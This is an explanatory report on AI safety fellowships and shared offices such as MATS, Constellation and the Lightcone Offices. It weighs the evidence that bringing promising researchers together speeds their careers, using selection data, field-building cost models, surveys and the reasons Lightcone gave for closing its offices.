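# Fellowships and shared offices in AI safety and effective altruism: does bringing promising people together speed up their work?

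## What these fellowships and shared offices are

An AI safety fellowship is a selective, paid placement, usually lasting two to six months. Each fellow is new to the field and carries out a project under a more senior researcher, called a mentor, alongside a cohort of peers. Many fellows work in shared offices in Berkeley or London, near people who may later hire or fund them. In this report, "hub" means either one of these offices or a city that has several. The fellowships and offices developed together over about five years. Their organisers run both for much the same reason: they think capable people get to useful work faster when someone gathers them in one place.

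AI safety is the effort to keep advanced AI systems from doing severe harm. Constellation, a non-profit that runs a research centre in Berkeley, says it most wants to prevent humans permanently losing control of civilisation to AI systems, mass casualties or extinction, and authoritarian rule becoming entrenched on a large scale. Some of the work is technical, such as testing what a model can do or studying its inner workings, and some concerns law and policy. People in the field contrast it with capabilities work, which makes AI systems more powerful, though some companies employ people to do both.

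Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and carry out the ways of doing the most good. It took shape around 2010, largely in Oxford, and first became known for comparing charities that fight poverty and disease. Some of its members later turned to dangers that could affect all of humanity, including AI. EA and AI safety still share organisations and money. 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, came out of EA, and Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety work, has close ties to it. But the fellowships choose people for their research ability and concern about AI risk, and many applicants come from outside EA.

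Field-building, which funders also call capacity-building, is work that adds people, skills and institutions to a field. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* includes courses, student groups, career advice, conferences and grant-making in this category, as well as fellowships and shared offices. It estimates that a few dozen people worked full time on reducing risks from advanced AI in 2017, and over a thousand in 2025. It also cites an estimate by Constellation and Kairos, another field-building organisation, that programmes would train around 2,000 research fellows and about 300 other fellows in 2026. These figures may not be directly comparable, since some fellowships are part-time and remote. Even so, the number of fellows is very large compared with the number of people already employed in the field.

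### How a fellowship runs

MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security) is the largest and best-known technical programme, and its stages are typical. It places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort.

People first fill in a general application, describing their background and motivation and choosing one or more research tracks, such as empirical work, theory or policy. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports 2,203 applications for the summer 2026 round. A language model screened out those clearly below a minimum standard, leaving 1,991. Language models then graded the remaining applicants' materials against written rubrics. On the empirical track, research skills made up half of the score, technical execution 35 per cent and soft skills 15 per cent, and applicants whose experience was far from the mentors' subjects lost up to 40 per cent of their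 research marks. This stage removed the most people, leaving 804. MATS also gives a round figure of 600 for those who reached the last stage, which may refer only to the empirical track, where the count was 638.

Mentors handle the last stage of selection. Each mentor, or group of mentors with a common agenda, runs a "stream", and applicants apply to the streams they want, much as they would to PhD supervisors. In summer 2026 mentors showed interest in 519 people, usually by inviting them to an interview or a work test, and ranked 189. Of these, 126 received offers (5.7 per cent of all applicants) and the other 63 went on a waiting list. That rate is ordinary for the field. cleverhack's *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (2026), a directory on a personal website, cites estimates of 3 to 10 per cent for the selective full-time programmes and about 1.6 per cent for the one run by the AI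 company Anthropic.

MATS (2026) compared fellows' application data with the ratings their mentors later gave them. A standardised coding test predicted fairly well who got in, but its scores had roughly no correlation with mentors' ratings. The whole application explained 8, 34 and 26 per cent of the variation in ratings in three successive cohorts. Mentors rated only the people who got in, and a test that removes weak applicants will look uninformative among the strong ones who remain, so these results don't mean that admission is close to a lottery. The safer reading is that MATS can distinguish plausible fellows from implausible ones but cannot predict which of the plausible ones will do best.

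For its autumn 2026 cohort, MATS offered ten weeks in Berkeley or London, a stipend of $5,000 a month, and $8,000 a month for computing, since experiments on AI models are expensive to run. It also covered housing, meals and travel.

According to MATS's *Autumn 2026*, fellows meet their mentor for at least an hour a week and exchange messages in between. A research manager employed by MATS also meets most fellows weekly to help with planning and clear obstacles. Streams differ in how projects begin. In Anthropic's, mentors pitch ideas at the start, and fellows spend about a week trying some out before stating their preferences. At the Alignment Research Center, a small theory group in Berkeley, fellows work in the group's own offices and typically spend about a quarter of their time collaborating or learning about other people's research. Fellows traditionally hand in a research plan halfway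 through the program and present their results at a closing symposium.

MATS allows remote participation only case by case. It says this is because daily contact with the cohort and with nearby people in the field is a core part of the programme.

After the symposium, fellows either look for a job or apply for an extension of 6 to 12 months with funding and mentoring, which can take place remotely. Roughly 80 per cent of those who applied in recent cohorts got one. Their support lasts roughly 8 to 14 months in total, rather than ten weeks. Measuring the effect of the ten weeks therefore requires separating it from the effect of the extension.

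### Four forms of the same idea

Constellation's seven-floor building in Berkeley houses several kinds of programme and, by Constellation's count, more than 25 organisations. Its flagship programme, the *Astra Fellowship*, is a mentored fellowship like MATS but longer. It lasts five months and pays $8,400 a month, and fellows doing empirical research also get about $15,000 a month for computing. Fellows share meals and seminars with others in the building, which draws over 300 visitors a week, and staff help them find jobs or start organisations afterwards. For the January 2026 cohort, 13 of the 34 mentors in strategy and governance worked at Coefficient Giving, so a fellow could be learning from the people who decide where much of the field's funding goes.

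A visiting fellowship has no mentor. Constellation's *Visiting Fellowship* is for people who already work full time on AI safety and who bring their own projects to Berkeley for three to six months. Constellation pays for their housing, travel and meals but gives no stipend. It sets no compulsory activities, though it expects visitors to be at their desks at least three days a week on average and does not accept remote participants.

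In a permanent shared office, organisations and individuals keep desks for as long as it suits them. Constellation has hosted teams on this basis for a fee, according to its *Advancing AI safety collaboration, talent, and insight*. The London Initiative for Safe AI is a similar office that houses LASR Labs, a 13-week research programme. An earlier shared office in Berkeley, the Lightcone Offices, closed in 2023.

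An event campus is a site where people gather intensively for days or weeks, for conferences, workshops and short stays. Lighthaven in Berkeley is the best-known example. Temporary residencies, such as those that effective altruists held in the Bahamas, last longer.

All four forms put people in the same place, but only the mentored fellowship adds supervision and a stipend. This difference helps separate the effect of mentoring from the effect of working near others. If the benefit comes from mentoring, a good remote programme should do nearly as well as MATS. Visiting fellows, who have no supervisor, should still gain a good deal if it comes from being near others.

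### From student project to company programme

MATS started in late 2021 as a part-time project run by Stanford students. Around the same time, Constellation was helping to run a one-month research programme on the internals of AI models and a short bootcamp that taught machine learning to experienced programmers. The first Astra Fellowship followed in the winter of 2023–24, with three-month projects. It overlapped heavily with MATS. Four mentors took fellows in both, and Constellation told a reader who asked how to choose that the main differences were the advisors and the location. Kairos started in mid-2024 and says it later took over SPAR, a large research training programme whose participants mostly work remotely.

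AI companies then began to run their own fellowships. Anthropic announced its fellowship as a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 fellows. It now runs several cohorts a year, and the one due to start in January 2027 has five tracks, including economics and policy, according to USC Viterbi's *Apply Today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026). OpenAI opened a pilot in September 2026 (OpenAI, 2026). Its fellows have OpenAI mentors but no access to the company's internal systems, and they can work remotely or at Constellation. Constellation's staff support both companies' programmes as well as Astra, so fellows on a company's programme may share an office with fellows on a charity's.

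During 2026 the programmes also grew in number and expanded beyond junior researchers. MATS added an autumn cohort, bringing its total to three a year, and will open applications for summer 2027 on 17 December. It has also created a residency for experienced researchers and plans to take up to 30 people a year from early 2027. In the autumn, Anthropic opened a residency for professors, founders and senior engineers from other technical fields. A separate Anthropic fellowship, advertised in *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow*, is for philosophers, lawyers, economists and others who will test and improve how Claude models reason in their subjects. That work is some way from safety research in the narrow sense, which shows how loosely the word "fellowship" is now used.

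Other new programmes are for people who do not do research. In summer 2026, Kairos and Constellation brought 27 generalists to Berkeley for the Generator Residency. *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* describes their projects, which included workshops, a talent directory and support for student groups. The organisers complained in *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers* that able junior people drift into research fellowships because those are the visible route, even when the work does not suit them. From January 2027, Constellation will also give three to six founding teams six months of desks and introductions, without funding them or taking equity.

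The terms now vary a great deal:

| Programme | Intended for | Length | Pay | Computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS fellowship, winter 2027 | New researchers and field-builders | 12 weeks | $6,400 a month | Up to $16,000 a month on technical tracks |
| Constellation, Astra | People moving into the field | 5 months | $8,400 a month | About $15,000 a month (empirical) |
| Constellation, visiting fellowship | People already in the field | 3–6 months | Costs only | None stated |
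| Anthropic Fellows (University of Chicago's *Anthropic Fellows Program*) | Technical people, any experience | 4 months | $3,850 a week | About $15,000 a month |
| Anthropic Residency | Senior people from other technical fields | 6 weeks to 6 months | $350,000–$500,000 a year, pro rata | Dedicated budget |
| MATS Residency (cleverhack) | Experienced researchers | 6–24 months | $155,000–$285,000 a year | No preset cap |

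### What "accelerates" can mean

Most of these programmes say that they accelerate people or research. The word covers four different claims.

A fellowship may bring in someone who would otherwise never have entered the field, such as a physicist. It may bring in someone who was coming anyway, but a year or two sooner. It may also help people produce more papers, experiments and working software in the same time, or produce better work, because a mentor steered them away from a dead end or someone at lunch knew that the idea had already been tried.

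One of these can happen without the others. A fellow who joins a mentor's ready-made project may publish quickly but learn little about choosing problems. Another may spend three months finding out that their research plan was wrong, which produces no output to count but may be worth more than a paper. An added career could mean decades of work, while an earlier start adds only the months or years saved.

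Any claim that one of these programmes sped up someone's work compares what happened with the counterfactual, which is what would have happened to the same person without the programme. In MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*, Thomas Larsen, who took part in 2022, says the programme helped him learn "at a >3x rate relative to the counterfactual". By his own account, he would otherwise have studied an abstruse piece of mathematics alone because he liked it. He may well be right about the speed-up, but nobody could observe how much he would have learned that way.

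Suppose a music school auditions 100 violinists and admits the best ten. Five years later, eight of the ten (80 per cent) play in professional orchestras, as do nine of the 90 it turned away (10 per cent). Suppose also that seven of the ten admitted players were already good enough to win orchestra seats without further teaching. The school then made the difference for one player in ten, which accounts for 10 points of the 70-point gap. The other 60 points are a selection effect, meaning a difference in outcomes that comes from who was admitted and not from what the school did.

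The figure that matters is seven, but no record contains it, so a researcher can only estimate it from people who closely resemble those admitted, such as the violinists who came eleventh and twelfth. If the school helped those seven players win their seats a year earlier than they would have alone, they gained seven years of playing between them, but a survey taken after five years would miss all of it.

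## The case for bringing promising people together

Supporters mainly argue that someone who brings others into the field can add several careers' worth of research, while doing the research themselves would add only one. Asya Bergal makes this argument at length in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026). She works at Coefficient Giving, on the team that funds MATS, Constellation, 80,000 Hours and many student groups, so she is partly defending her own team's grants, which came to over $150 million in 2025. In 2021 she split her time between this team and grants for technical safety research, and she later joined this team full time because she thought its work did several times as much good, perhaps ten times. She says technical research has since become a much better place to give, but she still thinks people badly underrate capacity-building.

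### The multiplier argument

Bergal thinks someone who could spend a short time on safety research will usually do more good by using that time to persuade an equally talented friend to make a career of it. The persuader gives up a little of their own research, but the friend's lifetime of research almost doubles the persuader's total impact.

This reasoning is older than the AI safety fellowships. In *The haste consideration*, Wage (2012) guessed that most people could recruit someone at least as effective as themselves in under two years. A person who did so and then retired would do at least as much good as one who sat idle for two years and then worked for the rest of their life. Wage concluded that a person's next two years could matter more than all the later ones. The example assumes that the recruit would otherwise have done nothing altruistic. A commenter on Bergal's post objected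 that people with long experience in public health or helping the homeless also feel pressure to move into AI. If a recruit's old job did half as much good as the new one, recruiting them gains only half as much as it would if they had been doing no good before.

The return on each year an organiser spends recruiting is N × L × q × p ÷ T, where N is the number of recruits, L the years each one stays, q their productivity relative to the organiser's, p the chance that they would not have come without the organiser, and T the years the organiser spent. The table uses invented figures to show how much the return depends on each term. In every row, one organiser spends two years recruiting one person.

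| Assumption | Years of work gained | Gain per year spent |
|---|---|---|
| The recruit is equally able and stays 30 years | 30 | 15 |
| The recruit is half as productive | 15 | 7.5 |
| The recruit had an 80 per cent chance of coming anyway | 6 | 3 |
| The recruit leaves after 5 years | 5 | 2.5 |
| Half as productive, 80 per cent likely to come anyway, and leaves after 5 years | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| The recruit would have come a year later anyway | 1 | 0.5 |

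If the result is below 1, the organiser would have done better to stick to research. The argument easily holds up against any one of the first three weaknesses, but not against all three together, because their effects multiply. It also fails if the organiser's only effect is that one person joins a year early.

A programme that only speeds people up therefore has to do so for many people at once, which fellowships can. If each of the 120 fellows in a MATS cohort started useful work six months sooner, the field would gain 60 years of work. Giving each fellow an hour a week with a mentor for ten weeks would take 1,200 hours of mentors' time, or about 0.6 of a working year. Selection, messages, staff and money add a good deal to what the programme requires, and an hour of a mentor's time may be worth several of a fellow's. But the field would still gain six years of work if only one fellow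 in ten started six months sooner.

80,000 Hours makes a similar calculation for BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety. Nearly 1,000 of the more than 7,000 people BlueDot has reached now work full time in the field. If the courses deserve credit for a tenth of those careers, BlueDot's seven staff have added about 100. But the tenth is an assumption. If the share were a hundredth, the courses would have added ten careers. At three years each, those careers would amount to 30 years of work, slightly less than the 35 that seven people would have put in since 2021. 80,000 Hours also notes that some alumni will leave and that facilitators from outside the staff did some of the work.

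The multiplier is a reason to recruit and train people, but not specifically to gather them in person, since training can happen online, as BlueDot's does. Bergal gives a more tentative reason for meeting in person, which is that programmes and events seem to work by letting newcomers talk with experienced people, ideally one to one. She speculates that meeting others at the same stage also makes a career change feel possible.

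### What direct work is worth

Training more safety researchers multiplies the value of direct work, so it achieves nothing if most of that work achieves nothing. One commenter on Bergal's post called most current work on alignment (making AI systems act as their developers intend) useless. The commenter still favoured some capacity-building, because they thought most of the good people do in AI safety comes from helping others understand the situation.

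Bergal thinks many of the people now joining large safety organisations, including Anthropic's safety teams and the UK's AI Security Institute, could found or help lead a capacity-building organisation and would do more good that way. She says she has no rigorous way to compare the two kinds of work.

Buck Shlegeris runs Redwood Research, a technical safety group in Berkeley, and so has made the opposite choice. He told her he did not know how many of those people had the ability, but that any who did should strongly consider it. He described MATS and Redwood as two philosophies for getting more safety research done, and thought MATS had proved "at the very least competitive". Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, agreed that people do too little capacity-building, but he wanted working researchers to do more of it. Each hour of his version takes more away from research, because it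 uses the time of the people whose research is worth most.

A newcomer's contribution also depends on who would have taken the job instead. If the runner-up would have been nearly as good, hiring the newcomer adds little. 80,000 Hours argues that the runner-up is often much worse, because although some safety jobs draw hundreds of applicants, the few who meet the standard tend to get several offers. If so, a programme contributes more by producing one more very strong candidate than ten more average ones, who would mostly add to the number of applicants.

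Good people may soon become even scarcer relative to funding. 80,000 Hours thinks it plausible, though far from guaranteed, that a stock-market listing by Anthropic could lead to a surge of donations to AI safety. A commenter on Bergal's post was more confident, and expected much more funding very soon, partly from Anthropic donors. The commenter concluded that the field would then run short of people and projects to fund, and that programmes should start now because they take time to produce results.

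### How easily people can be brought in

Bergal thinks her team's surveys show that programmes can reliably change people's careers, even if chance also plays a part. In 2020 and 2023 the team surveyed people who worked on global catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, including staff at AI companies and safety organisations and promising people early in their careers. One open-ended question asked them to list the four most important influences on their career path, and some people included answers such as "my partner".

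Of the 329 respondents in 2023, 60 per cent named at least one programme or organisation that the team was funding. University groups came first, with 82 mentions (25 per cent), followed by 80,000 Hours with 66 (20 per cent) and the EA Global conferences with 38 (12 per cent). The writing of Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent voice on AI risk, had 37.

The residential programmes were mentioned far less often. MATS, then called SERI MATS, had six mentions (2 per cent), and Redwood's two bootcamps had seven between them (2 per cent). Lightcone, which ran the Berkeley office that closed in 2023, had 15, but 12 of those were for its online forum, LessWrong. Constellation does not appear in the published list, whose lowest entries have five mentions.

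MATS had only started in late 2021, so few respondents could have attended it, whereas student groups had been running for years on many campuses. A fair comparison would divide each programme's mentions by the number of respondents who had taken part, but the published figures don't allow that. The survey therefore gives no reason to think that residential programmes work badly, but it also provides little evidence that they work well, since student groups and career advice account for much more of the 60 per cent than fellowships or similar programmes do.

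Bergal lists several weaknesses herself. Her team found respondents ad hoc, partly through capacity-building organisations. People who knew that Coefficient Giving was asking may have thought first of things it funds. The answers mostly reflect what happened between 2020 and 2022, before many people began entering AI safety without going through effective altruism. She says the team tries to correct for some of these problems when it uses the data.

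Even a perfect sample would leave two further problems. The team surveyed people who were in the field or close to it, so anyone who attended a programme and then lost interest was unlikely to be counted. And a person can sincerely call a programme one of their four main influences even if they would have ended up in the same job without it. The survey is decent evidence that programmes influenced many careers, but it can't show how many of those careers would not have happened otherwise, which is the p in the sum.

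Bergal also argues that programmes and events do not have to be exceptional to work. She has seen fairly ordinary workshops change careers, whereas a few books and blogs have had enormous influence and most have had almost none. If she is right, many more people could run a useful programme than could write a useful book.

### How long people stay

Bergal's example assumes that the friend stays "for the rest of their life". Hardly any published figures test this, but a model that the Center for AI Safety commissioned in 2023 shows how much the assumption could matter. *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* measures programmes in quality-adjusted research years. One such year is a year of work done now by an average research scientist at peak productivity, on a topic about as relevant to safety as making models resist deliberately misleading inputs. The model covers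 60 years for each participant. For each year, it multiplies the hours of research by the relevance of the topic, the person's productivity, the chance that they are still in AI research and a discount for work done later. It then adds up the years and adjusts for ability and type of job.

A student group at a top university yielded 2,800 research years per million dollars before the adjustments for productivity, leaving and lateness, and 140 after them, a twentyfold fall. The figure for the Atlas Fellowship, a ten-day residential programme for high-school students, fell about seventyfold, from 340 to 4.7. Paying an established scientist to switch to safety research yielded 170.

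These inputs are guesses, many of them quick, and the modellers did not check the Atlas figures with its main organisers. The figure for the scientist is also generous, since it assumes someone ten times as able as the average researcher. With an average scientist it would be 17, well below the student group but still above Atlas. The safest lesson is that programmes lose more when their participants are younger. Atlas lost the most because its participants were years away from doing any research, and the student group lost the least because some of its members were already PhD students. Fellows at MATS or Astra start research in their first weeks, so those programmes should lose less than either.

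The modellers counted research done a year from now as worth 20 per cent less than research done today, because early work can shape a young field. A 30-year career that starts today is then worth only about five years of present-day research. Someone who starts a year earlier and retires at the same age adds a fifth to the value of their career, compared with a thirtieth if there were no discount. A discount this steep is a reason to put more weight on accelerating careers and less on adding new ones. The modellers acknowledge that others think later work will matter more, because the best safety research will need more advanced AI models to study.

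In *How the Haste Consideration turned out to be wrong*, written nine years after Wage's essay, Ryan Carey drew a related conclusion from the history of effective altruism (EA). He argued that a movement stops growing once it has reached most of the people open to its ideas, so early recruiting only gets it to full size sooner. EA's growth slowed from more than 50 per cent a year around 2010 to about 10 per cent a year in 2018–2020. Carey saw a similar pattern in AI safety, though that field has since grown a great deal.

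He also found recruiting harder after he had persuaded his closest friends. This is less of a problem for a fellowship that advertises to strangers and turns most of them away.

Carey's other complaint was that recruits do not change their minds when the recruiter does. A commenter replied with a hypothetical case in which a year of recruiting produces two years of work on one cause, and the recruiter later decides that another cause is ten times as important. If only a quarter of the recruits' effort moves to the new cause, that is half a year of work at ten times the value, or five times what the recruiter would have achieved by spending the year working on the original cause. Carey said the point had changed his thinking a lot, but he still thought recruitment was a poor way to prepare for changes of mind, because so few people switch in practice.

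### How much time people say they saved

The survey had no question about how much sooner people had started, so the evidence on speed comes from individual accounts. Bergal asked some people whose work she admires how they came to do it, and says she hand-picked the examples.

Only Catherine Brewer, who makes grants on AI governance at Coefficient Giving, estimates the effect in months. Knowing people in a student community in Oxford who already thought about AI safety led Brewer to take it seriously perhaps six months sooner. Brewer then did two summer fellowships and found the one at GovAI, a policy research group, especially helpful, but did not estimate how much time either saved.

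Julian Hazell, another Coefficient Giving grantmaker, would probably have found a way into AI governance anyway, but says a career grant and the GovAI fellowship made that happen much faster.

Max Nadeau, who now works on technical grants at Coefficient Giving, attended a small workshop in the San Francisco Bay Area in 2022. Someone he met there offered him a job as a teaching assistant at a Redwood bootcamp, with three weeks to learn the material. He had planned to stay in the area for three days and stayed six weeks. The job led to an internship at Redwood, where he got to know the person who later hired him. Nadeau calls the workshop "a major acceleration to my career" and also "extremely random". Chance meetings like this are a large part of the case for hubs, but they also make the benefit hard to measure, because most people at any workshop will not meet their future employer, and those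 who don't are unlikely to appear in a collection like Bergal's.

Marius Hobbhahn makes the strongest claim. He paused a PhD to join MATS in early 2023, decided that nobody was testing AI models for deception, and founded Apollo Research to do it. "Apollo definitely wouldn't exist without MATS," he says, because MATS gave him time to develop a plan and find his first colleagues. But he also credits personal grants, encouragement from people in the Bay Area, his mentor and Apollo's first donors. He may be right that Apollo needed all of these, but then each funder could claim full credit for Apollo, and adding up their claims would count it several times.

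Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS and went through its pilot, ranked seven influences on his path. He put his university's EA group first, a workshop that brought him from Australia to Berkeley third, MATS's online reading group fifth, and MATS's in-person research phase last. But he says the in-person phase gave him time to think deeply and was crucial to expanding MATS.

Several of these people also describe encouragement or a sense of belonging, which may have mattered as much as anything they learned. The accounts make it plausible that meeting the right people can save someone months, but they don't show how often that happens.

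### Whether newcomers can keep up with AI

A commenter on Bergal's post thought that perhaps half of the people who start in AI safety over the next year will never catch up with the best AI systems at research, an objection that did not exist when Wage wrote. The commenter expected AI to outperform top human experts by 2028 and would already put less effort into the early stages of recruitment.

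AI systems have since become much better at research. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) tested AI models and 24 human experts on eight open-ended problems in AI research, with at least two experts on each problem. Participants proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while the same AI coding agent did all the programming, so that only judgement differed. Each attempt had up to 40 hours on one high-end chip. Compared with the best expert attempt on each problem, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing time (95 per cent interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost. Since December 2025 the leading models' efficiency has doubled roughly every three months.

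A new fellow on an empirical project does much of the same work, designing experiments on a problem that a mentor has already chosen. But the test did not include choosing a problem, and each task had a clear score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, an earlier model, Opus 5.0, was about half as efficient, though with so few tasks that could be chance. Gains in the quality of final results have also been much slower than gains in the speed of reaching them, doubling about every 15 months. None of the 540 model submissions they classified contained a wholly new component, but none of the experts' submissions did either.

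In the summer, people were still better than AI models at deciding which research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), a project from Anthropic's fellowship, asked models which of two AI safety proposals was better and compared their answers with the judgements of experienced researchers. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing and an estimated 77 per cent for human researchers. Newer models may well do better. For now, a fellowship that teaches people to choose problems prepares them for work that will probably last longer than running experiments.

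Another commenter asked Bergal whether the prospect of powerful AI arriving soon should favour direct work. She agreed that it counts somewhat against programmes for high-school students. But she said that people, including some university students, often go from first getting involved to doing useful work in under a year, so most capacity-building still looks very good even if little time remains.

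Her reply is a good answer to the worry that training takes too long, and short timelines make speed more valuable. Suppose AI takes over most research in three years. Someone who needs a year to become useful would have two productive years, and a fellowship that halved the wait would raise that to two and a half, a 25% gain. But her reply doesn't settle whether newcomers will fall behind. Someone could become useful within a year and be overtaken by AI in the next, which would cut the 30-year career assumed in the multiplier argument to a year or two.

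One commenter answered the objection by saying that capable newcomers would use AI to fill the gaps in their knowledge, and that nobody needs five years of research experience to contribute. The objector accepted this. But they expected that people without some minimum understanding of AI safety would soon have nothing to add, even as managers of AI agents, and that mentors would gain little from working with them. The objector also agreed that the problem is much smaller in policy and communications, but most fellows still train for research.

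## The case that hubs can do harm

The case for bringing people into a field depends on the field doing some good. In January 2023 the people who ran a large shared office in Berkeley decided they could no longer assume this, and told its members it would close.

### Why the Lightcone Offices closed

Lightcone Infrastructure is a small non-profit that runs the LessWrong forum, where much of the public discussion of AI risk takes place. In August 2021 it opened the Lightcone Offices for people working on effective altruism, existential risks (those that could end humanity or permanently ruin its future) or "rationality" (trying to think more clearly and with less bias). About 100 people had more or less permanent access, and Lightcone estimated that 500 to 600 used the offices at some point. Three research groups had their main office there, and many MATS fellows came for two and a half months.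 Rent, food and contractors cost about $110,000 a month.

The Lightcone offices closed on 24 March 2023. In *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices*, Habryka and Pace (2023) published the messages they had sent members two months earlier to explain the decision. Oliver Habryka led Lightcone, and Ben Pace was on the team that managed the offices.

Habryka had thought of the offices as a way to speed up a community that was already doing good, so their value depended on whether that community was, in his words, "roughly on track to solve the world's most important problems". By January he seriously doubted that its work was good for the world. If the work was harmful, offices that helped the community do more of it would add to the harm.

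Suppose a hub makes everyone in it 20 per cent more productive. It then increases whatever good or harm their work does by 20 per cent. The staff might run the hub equally well in either case, and a count of visitors or finished papers would be the same.

The collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 did a lot to change Habryka's mind. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of the largest donors to effective altruism, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. Habryka thought FTX was extreme in scale but not very different in kind from the rest of the community, which he accused of being somewhat deceptive and of using crude calculations of good consequences to justify aggressive plans. In a note from October 2022, he had already worried that much of the work to build up AI safety and EA, including his own, was making things worse.

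Pace objected to where the benefits went. He thought some of the main projects drawing on the community's money and people, including FTX, OpenAI and Anthropic, did not share the values he cared about, such as integrity and truth-seeking. Groups that did share them had closed or gone without support.

These are judgements about a whole community, and neither man tried to weigh its benefits against its harms. Habryka said he was not confident about the details and would probably return to building up the community one day. He also suspected that some of his gloom came from watching his social world become more professional and lose what he had liked about it. The messages are a good argument for pausing to check whether a hub is helping, but much weaker evidence that this one did harm.

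Pace also had practical reasons. Lightcone was renovating a hotel nearby, and he thought he needed to spend at least a fifth of his week in any space he was responsible for. He also found it hard to experiment with an office, because its managers have promised people desks and are then expected not to interfere. He would rather have met the MATS fellows at a four-day workshop and invested further in a few of them than housed them all for a whole programme.

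Money may also have played a part, though neither Habryka nor Pace gave a shortage of funds as a reason for closing. In *Where did/does Lightcone get the money to run?* (2023), an EA Forum discussion, Habryka said FTX's charitable fund had provided a good deal of Lightcone's money in 2022. When FTX collapsed, he and Pace lost a funder as well as their trust.

Before the announcement, Pace interviewed the leaders of the three resident groups and 13 other members for about 45 minutes each. He heard of good effects he had not known about, though he did not say what they were, and came away more hopeful about building something similar. The managers described their worries first-hand, but nobody published a count of the research, jobs or new organisations that came out of the offices.

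### Who got in, and what people felt able to say

Pace's account of how he chose members is more reliable, since he made those decisions himself. He let people in if Lightcone respected their work on existential risk, or if they were in good standing with the EA community, which could mean having widely read research or a large grant from FTX or Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). He kept out people who would drive others away or who had broken serious norms, for instance by lying. Pace wrote that standing had dominated many of his choices over the previous year, even as he came to doubt that the people who had it cared about ethics or had done great work. Habryka admitted that he had made a related mistake by giving in to strong social pressure to keep out interesting people who were slightly awkward.

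When a shared office admits people based on their reputation, one funder's opinion can count several times. A researcher might win a grant, get into the office because of it, meet respected people there, and then look more established when applying for the next grant. Each step looks like a separate endorsement, but all of them follow from the funder's first decision. This risk remains, since Coefficient Giving funds Constellation and also supplies many of Astra's mentors in strategy and governance.

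Pace also thought that money and status were attracting people who mainly wanted an interesting, well-paid job among pleasant colleagues. One member told him they often couldn't tell whether a newcomer asking about research was curious or was working out how to get rewarded. Another person had joined the offices to help find "the next Eliezer Yudkowsky or Paul Christiano", two of the field's most influential thinkers, but turned out to know little about Yudkowsky. Hundreds of people used the offices, so it isn't possible to judge from two stories how common this was.

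Habryka has since made a similar complaint about MATS. In a 2025 online exchange, he told MATS's Ryan Kidd that the typical fellow had been getting worse for several cohorts, and that half of them could not really explain why AI might threaten humanity's survival. Kidd said this was wrong, citing rising mentor ratings, coding scores and job placements, and an acceptance rate that had fallen from 33 per cent in summer 2022 to 4.3 per cent in summer 2025.

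Habryka replied that the acceptance rate would also fall if a programme had become prestigious and was attracting people who had learned to look right for it. He guessed that ratings had risen because more of the mentors now wanted only skill in machine learning. Kidd largely agreed about the mentors but thought the change was good. Much of their disagreement is therefore about what a fellow should be good at. The claim that half of the fellows can't explain the danger is a separate matter, and MATS could check it with a short questionnaire at the closing symposium.

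Another mentor in the same exchange thought most projects at a recent MATS poster session were shallow. He blamed incentives. Even when mentors want fellows to spend their time thinking, a fellow's career benefits most from a finished project that others can easily judge. For his latest group, he had picked people who would be happy to sit and think for the whole programme.

The messages about the closure also contain evidence that people were trying to narrow the debate. Habryka reported that several influential people had recently asked him to delete LessWrong posts or threaten their authors with sanctions. The posts argued that OpenAI did not take safety very seriously, that releasing engineered genes into wild mosquitoes was a good way to fight malaria, and that research on enhancing human intelligence was worthwhile. None of those who complained had first posted a reply. Habryka thought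 members of the forum would have discussed most of these ideas openly seven years earlier. He also thought some of the best ways to avoid extinction, including slowing AI down, had become hard to raise in EA and AI safety circles.

He received these requests himself, which makes them better evidence than his general sense of the mood. But they concerned a website, which people can read from anywhere. A shared office could increase the pressure, because someone who disagrees in public may have to eat lunch with the people they criticised, and may need a job or a grant from them later. It could also reduce the pressure, since people often find it easier to raise a doubt over lunch than in writing. The messages don't show which effect was larger at Lightcone.

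In the EA Forum discussion of the closure, Habryka accused the philosopher William MacAskill, one of effective altruism's founders, of repeatedly trading the community's health and honesty for popularity. He said others held similar views but he seemed to be the only one who had told the wider community. One reader replied that many people had found his comment shockingly unprofessional. Habryka withdrew some of the details after talking to MacAskill. The episode supports his point that people suffer for speaking up, but it also shows why some wait until they are sure of their facts.

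Many AI safety researchers had told Habryka that they found it hard to think clearly in Berkeley's social scene, and that leaving the city, or keeping some distance from the core of the community, had led to "better thoughts". This claim bears most directly on where people should work, but he said he did not know whether evidence would support it. People who have just left a place they disliked tend to feel that their thinking has improved, whether or not it has. Researchers who left and got less done may also have been less likely to tell him. Comparing the same researchers' work before and after a move could test the claim, but Habryka had only their reports.

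MATS has tried to guard against groupthink. In *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns*, Kidd (2023) took seriously the worry that fellows would defer to their mentors and stop questioning important assumptions. MATS therefore chose mentors who disagreed with one another, invited speakers with opposing views, and mixed fellows from different streams in housing and discussion groups. A month into the in-person phase, each fellow had to submit a plan that named the danger they were working on and explained how the project would help. Kidd also noted that fellows spent far more time with one another than with their mentors, and that several had changed mentors when their interests diverged.

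The changes of mentor are a small sign that fellows did not feel bound to the person who had picked them. The other measures are precautions, and Kidd gave no evidence on how well they worked. Time with peers may keep fellows from deferring to a mentor, but it doesn't stop them from agreeing with one another, especially when they live together and hope to work for the same few employers.

### What Lightcone built next

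The hotel was the Rose Garden Inn, which Lightcone had bought with a loan of about $16 million from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who funds AI safety work. Lightcone had planned to move the offices there, but turned it into the Lighthaven campus. In early 2025 a reader asked how the team could regret one shared space and prioritize another. Habryka replied in the comments on *Shutting Down the Lightcone Offices* that Lighthaven differed from the offices in several ways.

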